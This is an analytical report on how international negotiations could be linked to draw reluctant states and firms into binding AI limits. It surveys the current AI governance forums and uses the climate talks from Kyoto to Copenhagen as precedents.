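# Linking international negotiations on AI to bring in states and firms that refuse binding limits

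## What does it mean to link two negotiations?

Linking two international negotiations means making the result of one, or access to its benefits, depend on the result of the other. The trade lawyer Trachtman (2002) gives the example of the United States declining to trade with Myanmar until Myanmar meets certain standards on human rights or democracy. A government links separate subjects like these because it wants something on one and has something to offer or withhold on the other.

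The same approach could help in governing artificial intelligence. Researchers have drafted many international agreements that would restrict the most powerful AI systems, but some of the states and companies that matter most do not want such restrictions. They might accept them in exchange for chips, market access or a trade deal.

### Tracks, limits and free-riders

A negotiating track is a set of talks with its own mandate, participants and expected result. Two working groups at one conference can be separate tracks, and so can a tariff negotiation and a security dialogue held in different places.

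A binding limit is a restriction that the law obliges a state or firm to keep, unlike a voluntary pledge such as a company's promise to test its models before release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate any AI model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. A cap of that kind would be a binding limit if it were written into a treaty and then into national law.

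Limits of this sort invite free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. In an invented example, ten states consider a limit. Each state that keeps it gives up 5 units of whatever it values and makes all ten states, including itself, safer by 1 unit each. If all ten keep the limit, each gains 10 and gives up 5, for a net gain of 5. But if one state stays out while the other nine keep the limit, it gives up nothing and still gains 9. Staying out leaves a state 4 units better off than joining, however many others join. If all ten governments reason this way, none of them restrains itself and they all end up with zero.

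Leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places or firms outside the agreement, makes matters worse. For example, a developer might shift its training runs to a country with no cap. The outsider (a state or firm that has not accepted a given commitment) then gains that business as well as the agreement's safety benefits, which shrink because the restricted activity continues.

### Signing, joining and staying out

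A state that has signed a treaty is not necessarily a party to it. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state is a party once it has agreed to be bound and the treaty has taken effect for it. A signatory may meet neither condition. For some treaties, signature expresses consent to be bound, but large ones usually require ratification, a later formal act. Before ratification, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, signature only authenticates the text and shows that the state is willing to continue the treaty-making process. The interval gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws.

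Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that signed a cap on training runs could therefore go on training large models while its parliament deliberated, but rushing to train models far above the cap before it took effect would expose the state to accusations of bad faith.

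An international instrument's title is a weak guide to whether it is binding. Governments often call an agreement a "declaration" because they do not mean to create obligations, but some declarations bind their parties as a treaty would. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a briefing from a British research programme on development and diplomacy, observes that non-binding mechanisms attract participants more easily because they have no built-in penalty for non-compliance. The AI agreements that impose the fewest obligations can therefore have the widest participation.

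A large majority of states cannot simply adopt binding limits and apply them to everybody. Under Article 34 of the United Nations convention on treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (a state that is not a party) without its consent. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a legal commentary on the parallel rule for treaties involving international organisations, describes this as a fundamental principle of international law. Under the neighbouring articles, a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend it and the state expressly accepts it in writing. A right is easier to confer because the law presumes assent, but a state that exercises the right must meet any conditions the treaty attaches. The one real exception is that a treaty rule can come to bind outsiders once it is recognised as customary international law, which looks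 like a slow route for a technology this new.

Other states cannot outvote a state that refuses a treaty, so they must persuade, pay or pressure it. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties leaves the parties free to change their own conduct towards an outsider, for instance by selling it fewer chips, as long as their other agreements allow that. Pressure does not necessarily invalidate the resulting consent. Article 52 voids a treaty procured by the unlawful threat or use of force, but its text does not extend to economic pressure.

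Treaties bind states, and a company acquires duties when a state passes a law or imposes a licence condition. Non-binding texts mostly follow the same pattern. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is non-binding and addresses governments, offering companies only ethical guidance. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that governments also decide whether companies and other non-state actors take part in the talks, typically at the consultation stage.

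### Five ways to build a link

The tightest way to link two negotiations is to require that neither concludes without the other. Two rival powers might agree that a cap on training runs and a relaxation of chip export controls will take effect on the same day or not at all. Economists call this requirement a tie-in, and *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001), a formal model of trade and pollution talks, found that it helps cooperation in some cases and not in others. One practical difficulty is that negotiators also have to agree on what to link. Leebron (2002), in *Linkages*, points out that when they tie human rights to trade, they must first agree which rights are important enough to include, which they would not have to do if the two agreements were separate. The treaties also have to state the link. If they don't, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets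 the other parties respond to a serious breach by suspending only the treaty that was broken.

A conditional commitment is looser, and one state can make it alone. It is a promise that takes effect only if others do something specified, called the trigger. For example, a government might pledge to stop training models above a certain size once inspectors confirm that two named rivals have stopped. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) explains the advantage with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard two-player case in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. An unconditional promise to cooperate cannot solve the dilemma, because the other side still gains by defecting. If the promise depends on the other side cooperating, that side must choose between mutual restraint and none, and mutual restraint is better for both.

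The "conditional AI safety treaty" that Scholefield and colleagues propose is conditional in a different sense. It would oblige states to pause a model's development when AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test such systems, find an unacceptable risk. The condition depends on the model's risk, not on what other governments do, so it gives an outsider no new reason to join.

Multilateral treaties usually contain a conditional promise too, in the form of an entry-into-force threshold, which sets the number or weight of ratifications needed before the treaty binds anyone. An AI treaty might take effect only after thirty states ratify, including every state that hosts more than a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. If the negotiators specify nothing, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires all of them to consent, which gives each one a veto. A lower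 threshold removes most of these vetoes, but requiring particular states to take part restores theirs. That requirement also creates room for a holdout, meaning an outsider that delays joining to get more in return for joining. Under Article 55, a treaty does not lapse merely because departures bring the number of parties below the threshold, unless its text provides otherwise.

Members can also reserve a benefit for states that accept the limits. For example, they could share time on a jointly owned supercomputer only with those states. This works only while members can withhold the benefit. According to Leebron, the United States opposed China's entry into the world trade system for years partly because China's membership would have stopped the United States from linking trade to human rights and Taiwan.

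Members can also penalise outsiders, for example by barring AI services from their markets if the developer is based in a state that has not ratified the agreement. An agreement that reserves benefits for members or penalises outsiders is called a club. Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives that researchers have suggested for an AI treaty.

Whether a measure counts as a benefit withheld or a penalty imposed depends largely on the starting point. A state that has bought advanced chips freely for years will see a members-only chip supply as a punishment, while a state that never had them may see it as an offer. The political scientist Kenneth Oye, whose scheme Leebron discusses, tried to separate extortion from exchange by looking at the state that insists on the link. If that state would gain from cooperating on the first subject whatever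 the other did on the second, its refusal to cooperate is extortion; otherwise the deal is an exchange. A government that would profit from selling chips anyway, but withholds them to obtain a limit on AI, would be engaged in extortion. If it regards the sale as a strategic sacrifice, it is offering an exchange. Leebron doubts that the distinction is so clear, because it depends on the status quo and on what each side wants. The chip case supports his doubt, since officials within one government could disagree about which description fits.

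### Linking subjects and linking participants

Negotiations can be linked by subject or by participants. Linking by subject ties AI limits to another issue, such as trade terms. Linking by participants puts states that accept limits in one track and states that do not in another, and makes progress in each track depend on progress in the other.

Sebenius pointed out in *Negotiation arithmetic* (1983) that negotiators can choose which issues and parties a negotiation includes. Adding an issue can produce joint gains where none existed. If state A would lose by accepting a limit and state B would lose by opening its market, neither deal happens alone, but the two together may leave both states better off. Adding an issue can also let the stronger side use its power for a one-sided gain. Leebron cites the agreement on trade in services as an added issue that made a difference, since many members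 of the trade system would not have joined that agreement on its own.

Some subjects are already connected before negotiators link them. Developers train large models on chips, so a deal on chips affects a limit on training, whereas a deal on fishing rights does not. *The Role of Issues in Negotiation*, a review of experiments and case studies, distinguishes substantive linking, which joins connected subjects, from tactical linking, which joins unconnected ones. Trachtman argues that linking trade to anything is always a political decision. The two points are compatible, because a real connection gives governments a better argument for a link, but they still have to decide to make it.

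Dividing the participants is a way to try to work around a refusal to accept binding limits. Treaty law already allows this through the optional protocol, in which some parties to a treaty take on further duties that the rest decline; the United Nations Treaty Collection describes the result as a "two-tier system". For example, every state might report serious AI incidents, and a smaller group might also cap training runs. The UN climate talks ran on two tracks after 2007, one for the countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol and one, opened at Bali, that included the United States, which had stayed outside the protocol. This arrangement keeps refusers in the talks, but it gives them little reason to leave the looser track unless the states in the stricter track make their own commitments depend on what happens in the looser one.

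### Four reasons to refuse

How much a link can do depends on why the outsider is outside. The reasons below apply to companies as much as to governments.

A free-rider believes in the danger but wants others to deal with it. Links suit this case best. In the ten-state example, any membership benefit or penalty worth more than 4 units makes joining the better choice. A threat by the other nine to drop their own limits would also work if the tenth believed it, because it would then get 5 by joining and nothing by staying out. But nine states that hold back without the tenth still gain 9 each and give up 5, so carrying out the threat would leave each of them 4 worse off. Much of the formal theory of treaties is about whether such threats are credible.

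A state that fears losing a race would accept the limit if it could be sure its rival had accepted it too. Scholefield and colleagues report a concern that competitive pressure between states could lead them to neglect safety. Conditional commitments and thresholds address this concern because nobody has to move first, provided that each side can check what the other is doing. Better tariff terms probably do not, because few governments would give up what they regard as a decisive military advantage for access to a market.

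A government that doesn't believe in the danger is harder to bargain with than a free-rider. An offer of "we will hold back if you do" has no value to a government that sees no point in anyone holding back. Offering it something else it values can still work, but the offer must be larger. The sceptic counts none of the safety its own restraint would bring, so in the ten-state example it needs more than 5 units where the free-rider needed more than 4. Once it has received the benefit, it has every reason to keep only the parts of the bargain that others can observe. If it came to believe in the danger, it would accept a smaller offer. Haas argued in *Why Collaborate?* (1980) that changing knowledge, together with changing objectives, alters which issues states define and link. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm from AI, so they want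 compulsory incident reporting.

Other governments might tolerate the limit itself but object to oversight by foreign inspectors or an international body with power to halt a national project. They can cite the preamble of the Vienna Convention, which lists the sovereign equality of states and non-interference in their domestic affairs among the principles of international law. A link can put economic pressure on these governments, but it does not address their objection and may well reinforce it, since they already object to foreign interference. A more promising approach is to redesign the limit so that each country's own institute could audit the models built there and the other institutes would recognise its results.

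Governments often have a mix of these motives and can conceal the true one. A free-rider that hopes for payment benefits from claiming disbelief, because governments that don't believe can demand a larger payment.

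## Which AI negotiations exist, and who stays outside them?

By late 2026 governments were discussing AI in at least half a dozen multilateral settings, and in narrower arrangements such as the US-China dialogue and Pax Silica, a US-led group on technology supply chains. Only one of the multilateral settings had produced a treaty, and as of October 2026 that treaty did not yet bind anyone.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

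The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The negotiations took roughly two years and also included observer states from outside Europe, companies and civil society groups, according to *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026) by the Berlin think tank GPPi. Parties must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

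In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed the EU and 20 states as signatories of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Five of those states (the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay) do not belong to the Council of Europe. A Council of Europe leaflet describes all G7 members as signatories, but France, Germany and Italy have not signed separately, so the leaflet apparently counts the EU's signature as theirs.

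Only the EU has ratified the treaty, in May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it would bind nobody before April 2027.

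This threshold is low and requires no particular state to ratify, so holdouts cannot explain the delay. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, reports an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gain the reputational benefit as soon as they sign, while ratification can require parliamentary approval and new domestic rules. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of its parties would also monitor how each party implements it. If these burdens explain the delay, tying an incentive to ratification would achieve more than tying it to signature.

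The obligations are also narrow. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), a party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine the other measures, while the EU will apply the principles through its own AI Act. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A cap on training runs would therefore regulate an activity that the convention largely does not cover.

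Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted by SecurityWeek, argues that the principles are so broad and carry so many caveats that it is questionable whether anyone can enforce them effectively. The same caveats probably made it easier for the United States to sign. A party can leave on little more than three months' notice.

China and India did not take part in drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention, and they cannot join it today. A state outside the Council that was absent from the negotiations needs an invitation, which the Council can issue only after the treaty enters into force and with the consent of every party. Outsiders lose little by waiting, because the convention reserves almost nothing for its parties except a seat at the conference, and it encourages them to include non-parties when they exchange information about AI risks.

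### The AI summits

Governments commit to less at the AI summits than under the convention, and more of them take part. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Companies made voluntary safety commitments at the second, in Seoul in 2024.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. Britain wanted a more specific text and the United States wanted less regulation,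 so a redraft that satisfied one might well have put off the other.

Both governments returned at New Delhi in February 2026, where more than 80 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration built on voluntary initiatives. The declaration placed no obligations on the United States, and American support for it did not reflect a change of position. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

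Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. A government that refuses to sign one declaration can sign the next on the same terms as everyone else, so it faces little beyond a few days of bad publicity for refusing.

### The UN bodies and the call for a new institution

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on civilian AI, neither of which can impose obligations on states or companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on risks and benefits but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to all UN members, with sessions scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

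When the UN General Assembly appointed the advisory panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel has almost no powers and cannot inspect a laboratory or halt a project, so the objection is to the UN having a role at all, and weakening the panel would hardly answer it.

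Other leaders want the UN to do more. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (frontier models are the most capable ones). The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission support it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and that the statement remained open to further endorsements.

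The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, and governments to agree common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. These thresholds depend on a model's capabilities, not on other states' commitments, like the trigger in the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose. The call does not specify the thresholds. It creates neither an agency nor a legal duty, so it is best understood as a request to start negotiations.

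The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the list at the launch. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) also lists Japan and India as absent, and notes President Trump's opposition to AI safety measures. The other governments' reasons are less clear. A government can stay off an open list because it disagrees, prefers another forum, or wants to see who else signs, and the launch coverage gives no reason for Britain or France. The institution would start without the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers and whose participation it most needs.

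### Military AI

The Council of Europe's treaty excludes defence, and the mandates of the UN panel and dialogue cover only non-military AI. Countries discuss military uses in separate forums. The broadest is a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Around 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China both declined.

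The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the difficulty there as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries carry on. A commitment conditional on rivals doing the same might have eased this fear of losing a race, but the declaration invited each government to commit itself regardless of what its rivals did.

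### Two forums on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments discuss them in two places with different voting rules.

The first is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the monitoring project Automated Decision Research, covers the draft that the Dutch chair developed from 2024. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year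 later more than 70 held that view. On 5 September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons.

The parties' review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, then had to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and the final session ran past four in the morning on 21 November.

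The conference ended in a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to binding rules was still open. The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity.

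The opponents were blocking a protocol that would bind only the states that consent to it. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and the United States has preferred non-binding guidance. But if they were concerned only about their own legal duties, they could have declined to join and let the others go ahead. They may expect a protocol to stigmatise weapons they want to use, restrict their allies, or become customary law over time. Ukraine is fighting a war with such technology, yet it was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

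The second forum is the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote and can only make recommendations. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its disarmament committee that, according to the Red Cross's summary, calls for the negotiation of an instrument. The weapons convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of these states can vote in the General Assembly but not in the first forum.

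The second forum could put pressure on the states that block the first, because frustrated majorities have left the weapons convention before. Coalitions of willing states concluded separate treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008 after talks within the convention had fallen short. A state that wants to keep its veto therefore has a reason to concede enough to stop the majority from leaving. The November outcome fits this account, since the opponents accepted a deadline and a mandate to develop an actual instrument but kept its legal status open.

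But a simpler explanation is that the opponents could agree to two more years of talks because they can block the result in 2028 as easily as they blocked a binding mandate in 2026. The voting record also gives little sign that the General Assembly has changed their minds. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but was voting against its successor by 2025. The majority may have sped up the procedure, but it has not persuaded the main opponents to accept binding rules.

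The pressure would be stronger if the roughly 100 supporters announced that they would open treaty talks elsewhere if the experts did not recommend a binding protocol by 2028. Accounts of the November mandate describe no consequence for failure. The United States, Russia and China could still stay out of the new treaty, as they have stayed out of the mine and cluster munition treaties.

### Whether any track depends on another

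None of these multilateral tracks is formally conditional on another. They coexist, with overlapping members and subjects.

| Track | Legal force | Members or supporters | Main absentees or opponents | Reasons they have given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on parties once in force | 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified | China, India | None; they were not in the drafting and cannot yet accede |
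| AI summits | Non-binding | About 60 countries at Paris, more than 80 at New Delhi | US and UK, at Paris only | US: excessive regulation. UK: too vague, too little on national security |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Advisory | All UN members can join the dialogue | US and Paraguay voted against the panel's members | US: beyond the UN's mandate |
| Call for control of frontier models | Political appeal | 22 leaders at launch | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | US president opposes AI safety measures; others unclear |
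| Military AI summits | Non-binding | 35 of 85 countries attending in 2026 | US, China | Unclear; the Dutch minister pointed to fear of adversaries |
| Conventional weapons convention | A protocol would bind only states that accept it | 128 parties, about 100 for binding rules | US, Russia, Israel | Russia: existing law suffices. US: prefers non-binding guidance |
| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | Recommendation | 163 states in committee in 2026 | US and Russia, in the 2025 vote | As above |

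Some tracks have internal conditions. The Council of Europe's treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, and decisions under the weapons convention require consensus. The tracks are only loosely connected to each other. The UN panel reports to the Global Dialogue, but the dialogue's sessions do not depend on the panel's findings, and governments can ignore those findings without losing their place in the dialogue.

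Separate tracks let a government choose the commitments that suit it. The United States has signed the Council of Europe's convention and endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it refused the Paris statement, voted against the UN panel's members, declined the 2026 military declaration and has opposed a binding mandate on autonomous weapons. These refusals had no consequences for it in the tracks where it takes part.

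Making the existing tracks depend on one another would be difficult because most of them offer little that could be withheld from outsiders. The September call comes closest to offering something outsiders might want, since it proposes access to scientific expertise and trusted facilities for evaluating AI models. A club could reserve these for states that accept limits. The call instead proposes spreading them across regions so that the gap between countries does not widen, which is a reasonable aim but would remove the leverage. The expertise would matter least to the United States and China, which already have the most.

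## Did linked tracks bring reluctant states into the climate agreements?

Climate negotiators made progress in one track depend on progress in another, which the AI talks do not do. The European Union offered to renew its binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions in one track if the other moved towards a treaty covering all states. Almost every state eventually joined that treaty, the Paris Agreement of 2015, but it does not oblige any of them to meet an emissions target.

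### Kyoto's limits and the American refusal

The parent treaty is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, which set no binding emission limits. In Berlin in 1995, its parties agreed to negotiate firmer commitments for industrialised states and to exempt developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 accordingly limited only the industrialised states' emissions, to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012. China and India could ratify it without accepting any limit.

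Before the Kyoto conference opened, the U.S. Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution (U.S. Senate, *S. Res. 98*, 1997) by 95 votes to none (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). Senators opposed signing any treaty that limited industrialised states' emissions unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. They also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, citing job losses and trade disadvantages.

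The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators who vote. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty* gives the American target as 7 percent below 1990 levels. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. The senators had in effect made American participation depend on a condition that the Berlin decision had already ruled out.

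The American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol gave Russia a veto over whether it took effect. The protocol needed ratification by at least 55 states, and the industrialised states among them had to account for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1 percent of those emissions and Russia 17.4 percent. Without the United States, the other industrialised states accounted for 63.9 percent, and without Russia as well, they accounted for 46.5 percent.

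### Russia and the World Trade Organization

Russia could ratify at almost no cost. Kyoto set Russia's limit relative to its 1990 emissions, and Russian industry had collapsed since then. Emissions fell by about 30 percent between 1990 and 2000, according to Henry and Sundstrom (2007) in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*. They cite economists at the American group Environmental Defense who calculated that even if Russia's economy doubled by 2012, its emissions would reach only 86 percent of its limit. Russia could sell the unused part of its limit to other states, although the United States, a large potential buyer, had refused to ratify. Estimates of the income from these sales fell from $4–35 billion a year in 2001 to between $150 million and $2 billion in 2004.

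Yet Russia announced in September 2002 that it would ratify and then waited two years. President Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, argued that the protocol would choke growth, and Putin may have wanted to be sure that Illarionov was wrong. Holding out also let Russia demand more in return, because the EU, the protocol's main supporter, had a reason to offer something as long as ratification looked uncertain.

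Russia wanted easier entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the EU was one of the members it had to satisfy. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*, the EU had set six conditions in October 2003, all about opening Russia's energy market. The EU's main complaint was that cheap gas gave Russian exporters of metals and chemicals an unfair advantage. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary from April 2004, Kyoto gave Russia valuable leverage to persuade the EU to accept gradual price rises of about 20 percent a year.

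The EU and Russia signed a deal in Moscow on 21 May 2004. AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) reported that the EU dropped its demand for Russia to raise domestic energy prices to world levels, and that Russia in return pledged to move ahead with ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. Russia ratified it on 5 November, and it took effect on 16 February 2005.

There is good, though circumstantial, evidence that the EU's concession over the WTO helped secure Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. Business Recorder's *Russia gets EU deal on WTO, backs Kyoto* (2004) quotes Putin as saying that the EU's flexibility over the WTO "could not but have helped" Russia's attitude to ratification. In the same month his envoy to the EU, Sergei Yastrzhembsky, said that ratification would depend on whether others satisfied Russia's interests in areas such as the WTO. An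 economist at Environmental Defense told Henry and Sundstrom that his organisation had acted as a go-between and suggested the exchange to the European Commission. But neither side ever acknowledged a formal link. Putin denied that there was a bargain, and on the day of the deal he declined to guarantee ratification.

The deal helps explain why Russia ratified in 2004, but it is much harder to tell whether Russia would have stayed out without it. Putin also wanted to look like a reliable partner to Europe, and his economy minister described ratification as mainly a symbolic gesture for that purpose. Henry and Sundstrom conclude that the WTO concession was the deciding factor and that Putin's concern for image also favored ratification. But Putin made the decision practically alone, so their interviews with officials, experts and campaigners can't establish which motive mattered more.

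The EU got the protocol into force in return for its concession, but it got no cut in Russian emissions, because they were already far below Russia's limit when it joined the protocol. Russia did not enter the WTO until August 2012, after settling with the other members. The deal with the EU is the clearest case in the climate talks of a link that brought a reluctant state under a binding limit.

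### Two tracks after Bali

Kyoto's limits were due to expire at the end of 2012, and its parties began to negotiate new ones in 2005. Those talks could not commit the United States, because it was not a party, and they did not cover China or India. Governments therefore opened a second track at a conference in Bali in December 2007, under the parent convention, to which all three countries belonged.

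Governments disagreed about how closely to connect the Kyoto talks with the rest of the negotiations. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–15 December 2007* (2007), from a service that covers UN environmental talks day by day, lists three options: continue an informal dialogue, set up a formal group separate from the Kyoto one, or merge the work into a single process. China wanted parallel but independent processes, and the United States also supported two tracks. Several industrialised states stressed the connection between the Kyoto talks and the rest, while South Africa, speaking for the main bloc of developing countries, opposed any formal link. The conference chose to set up a separate group.

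Developing countries had good reason to oppose a formal link between the tracks, which would have let industrialised states hold back new Kyoto targets until China and India made commitments of their own. But some developing countries pointed out at the time that keeping the tracks separate was also risky, because industrialised states with Kyoto targets might "jump ship" and take on something weaker in the new track. Some governments proposed a "firewall" that would lock those states into the most demanding commitments, but the conference did not adopt one.

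The UNFCCC's *Bali Action Plan* (2007) loosely connected the tracks by calling for "commitments or actions" by all developed countries, "while ensuring the comparability of efforts among them". This covered the United States as well as the Kyoto parties, so American efforts in the convention track were supposed to be comparable to European efforts in the Kyoto track. The plan did not define comparability, though, and the word "or" let a government offer actions where others had accepted legal commitments.

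For developing countries, the plan foresaw actions backed by money, technology and help with building expertise, and the clause ends with the words "in a measurable, reportable and verifiable manner". India had proposed this word order. Because the verification phrase comes last, it can apply to the support as well as the actions, so a developing country could say it would act if the money verifiably arrived. This is the outline of a conditional commitment, but it includes no sums, dates or means of deciding who judges whether the condition has been met.

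The American delegation at first rejected the Indian wording in the final session. South Africa answered that developing countries were already accepting more than the convention expected of them, and Papua New Guinea told the United States to get out of the way if it would not lead. The delegation then accepted the wording, reportedly after phone calls to Washington. No other government had offered it anything new or threatened a penalty, but it was alone in its opposition in front of cameras, and the text committed it only to further talks.

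The largest change in any state's position that month was Australia's ratification of Kyoto, during the same conference. Australia had stayed out for as long as the United States had. It joined because the Labor party had just won a national election, and the linking of tracks played no part.

### Copenhagen and the EU's offer of 30 percent

Governments had agreed to finish both tracks in Copenhagen in December 2009, but neither produced a treaty. Late on the last scheduled evening, a small group of leaders wrote a political text, the Copenhagen Accord, outside both tracks. World Nuclear News' *Copenhagen ends in disappointment* (2009) names Brazil, China, India, South Africa and the United States among the drafters and points out that none of them had a Kyoto target. The states with binding limits had hoped to use those limits to draw the others in, but the others drafted the accord without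 them, and no European leader took part.

Several developing countries objected to how the accord was reached, so the conference only took note of it. Still, *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*, by the American climate policy institute C2ES, records that all the major economies made explicit emission pledges, including China for the first time, but that the accord set no clear path to a binding treaty. Each government chose its own pledge. Developed countries promised $30 billion for 2010–2012 and set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020, which the text tied to meaningful action and transparency by the recipients. According to the OECD, they first reached the annual goal in 2022.

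The EU came to Copenhagen with the most explicit conditional commitment in the climate talks. In March 2007 its leaders had promised to cut emissions by 20 percent from 1990 levels by 2020, whatever others did. They would raise the cut to 30 percent if other developed countries committed to comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The EU repeated the offer for years but never adopted the 30 percent target.

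One reason is that the EU's offer was small. The EU had emitted roughly 5.6 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 1990, so cutting another tenth of that would have removed about 0.56 billion tonnes a year, little more than 1 percent of the roughly 50 billion tonnes the world was emitting. In return, the EU was asking the United States and others to transform their energy policies. A government unwilling to act on its own account was unlikely to do so for a cut of that size.

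The EU's condition for a 30 percent cut was also vague. The EU had no agreed measure of a comparable reduction and no deadline for deciding whether others had offered one, and it would make that decision itself. At Copenhagen the United States pledged a cut of about 17 percent from 2005 levels, or roughly 4 percent from 1990 levels, subject to legislation that failed in the Senate in 2010. That pledge fell short by almost any measure. Even if it had been stronger, EU governments that disliked the cost of a 30 percent cut, Poland above all, could have argued that the condition was still unmet.

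Other governments had also attached conditions. Australia and Norway offered a range of targets depending on what the rest of the world did, and Japan made its entire pledge depend on a fair agreement with all major economies. In mid-2011, negotiators in the Kyoto track were still discussing the conditions that various industrialised states had set for accepting new limits. When several governments each wait for the others, somebody has to check whether a set of higher pledges would satisfy all the conditions at once, but the climate talks had no procedure for this.

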